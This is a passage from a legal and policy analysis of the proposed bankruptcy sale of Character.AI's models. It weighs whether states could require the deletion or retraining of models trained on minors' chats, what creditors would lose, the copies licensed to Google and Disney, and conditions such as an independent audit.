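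This distinction works reasonably well for cars. If a manufacturer tracks drivers in 2015, the tracking is plainly its own act. The distinction is harder to apply to a model, because the new owner keeps profiting from training that someone else did. A state would argue that Smirks and Pangs commits its own violation whenever it runs a model built on children's data without consent. The buyer would argue that it is using property it bought lawfully, and that the state's complaint is really about conduct in 2024.

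An older pollution case gives the states some help. In 1993, the appeals court for Delaware ruled that New Jersey could make a bankrupt company, Torwico Electronics, deal with hazardous waste it had left behind. The court distinguished the state's effort to end a continuing danger from a claim for payment. A model that reproduces children's messages might also count as a continuing danger, but nobody has published evidence that Character.AI's models reproduce chats. If a model only performs better because of the messages, it looks more like the profit from a past wrong.

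The states can reduce this risk before the sale. Sale orders often include a sentence preserving governments' power to regulate a buyer as the new owner of the property. The Character.AI order could go further and include a sentence providing that nothing in it prevents a state or the FTC from seeking to have a transferred model deleted or retrained because of how Character Technologies trained it. Smirks and Pangs might resist, since it would take on a risk the contract was meant to remove. But without such a sentence, the states might have to argue for years over whether they can sue.

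Once a buyer acting in good faith has completed the purchase, an appeal generally cannot undo the sale unless a court put the sale on hold first. This is probably the best reason to take Jones's proposed pause seriously.

### What creditors would lose

If Character Technologies is still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, a pause of about three months would use up the whole cash price of $24.7 million. The losses may have fallen since most of the staff left for Disney. Smirks and Pangs might also refuse to wait beyond the contract's December deadline.

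Creditors are already unlikely to be paid in full. The two deals would bring in about $37 million of new cash, not counting the $7.5 million Disney paid before the bankruptcy. The company estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, and it also has to pay the costs of the bankruptcy. If it still owes money under any of its settlements with families, those families would also lose from a lower price.

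Nothing public shows how much of the bid is for the models. They may be worth less than expected, because a buyer could fine-tune the open ones again if it had suitable chats and people who know how. The in-house models are harder to replace but older. The court could ask Smirks and Pangs how much less it would pay without particular models, and the answer would show whether creditors have much at stake.

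The states might therefore agree to drop their objection if the buyer deleted the models linked to minors' chats and trained replacements. The buyer would avoid a lawsuit over those models, and creditors would keep most of the price. The judge could make the agreement part of the sale order so that he could enforce it. Nobody would have to admit breaking the law, and the court wouldn't need to decide whether it could force a company to delete models.

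The obstacle is time, because the parties have to agree by the hearing on which models to delete, and they can't do that properly until someone has reviewed the records.

### Copies held by Google and Disney

Even if every model that Smirks and Pangs buys were deleted, Google might still have copies, because it licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024. Harrison Dupré puts that deal at $2.7 billion, more than 100 times the cash Smirks and Pangs would pay, although Google also hired the founders.

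It is unclear whether Google's licence gave it the legal right to use Character Technologies' technology, copies of the files, or both. The licence presumably excludes models that the company trained later, so Google may hold only older ones. Google is not a defendant in Kentucky's case, but the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, are.

Bankruptcy gives Character Technologies no easy way to take its technology back from Google. Under section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, a company that licenses intellectual property from a bankrupt owner can usually keep its rights even if the owner tries to abandon the agreement. A state that wanted Google's copies deleted would probably have to sue Google and prove that it had them. A sale order could at least require Character Technologies to disclose which models it had delivered to Google and when. The Rite Aid settlement would be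 a useful precedent for going further, because it required Rite Aid to tell outside firms to delete what they had received.

Disney is less of a concern if, as reported, its licence covers only code for training and safety. Disney could use that code to train new models on its own data. Deleting Character.AI's old models would not prevent this, but there would be no need to prevent it.

The word "safety" could cover a trained model, though. Chatbot companies often use small models to detect messages about suicide or sex, and they may train these on real conversations. If Disney's licence includes such a filter, the filter might have been trained on minors' chats. Deleting it could also make a service less safe, so a court would have good reason to treat it differently from a model that plays romantic characters. The court could find out whether the licence includes one by having the parties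 list every trained component that Disney will receive.

### Narrower conditions

An independent audit should come before any decision about deletion. The auditor would list the models, including retired ones, match each to its training data and test whether it reproduces minors' chats. The auditor would need access to the weights, the training records and the excluded chats. After the sale closes, the buyer would have the weights and Character Technologies would have the minors' chats, so the sale order would need to require both to cooperate. It should also bar Character Technologies from deleting the chats until the auditor has finished, and require it to delete them soon afterwards.

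An audit costs little compared with losing the models, but it achieves nothing unless the judge also specifies in the order what happens to a model that fails. In the 23andMe case, the ombudsman, Neil Richards, suggested letting the buyer take control of customers' data but not use it until the customers consented. Judge Shannon could similarly let Smirks and Pangs take all the models but not run any model until the auditor had cleared it. In the meantime, the platform would need another model, perhaps an open one without Character.AI's fine-tuning. Users would probably notice the difference, but they could keep their accounts.

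Retraining would be the best remedy for a model like Model B, which the company built by fine-tuning an open model. The order would need to set a deadline and ban the use of Model B's replies as training data, or the buyer would end up with Model C. An in-house model whose original training data included chats would probably have to be retired.

Retraining leaves the company with the commercial benefit it has already gained, as Jones would object, but destroying the models on 31 December wouldn't recover past revenue either. A regulator could claim that revenue as a creditor of Character Technologies, while the court decided separately what the buyer may run in future.

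Withholding the affected models from the sale would protect users more reliably than a promise by the buyer to retrain them later, because Smirks and Pangs would never have the weights. It would also be the easiest condition to check. But Character Technologies would still own the models, and creditors could ask to sell them to someone else. To prevent that, the order could require the company to delete them once the auditor had finished and no court or regulator still needed them as evidence.
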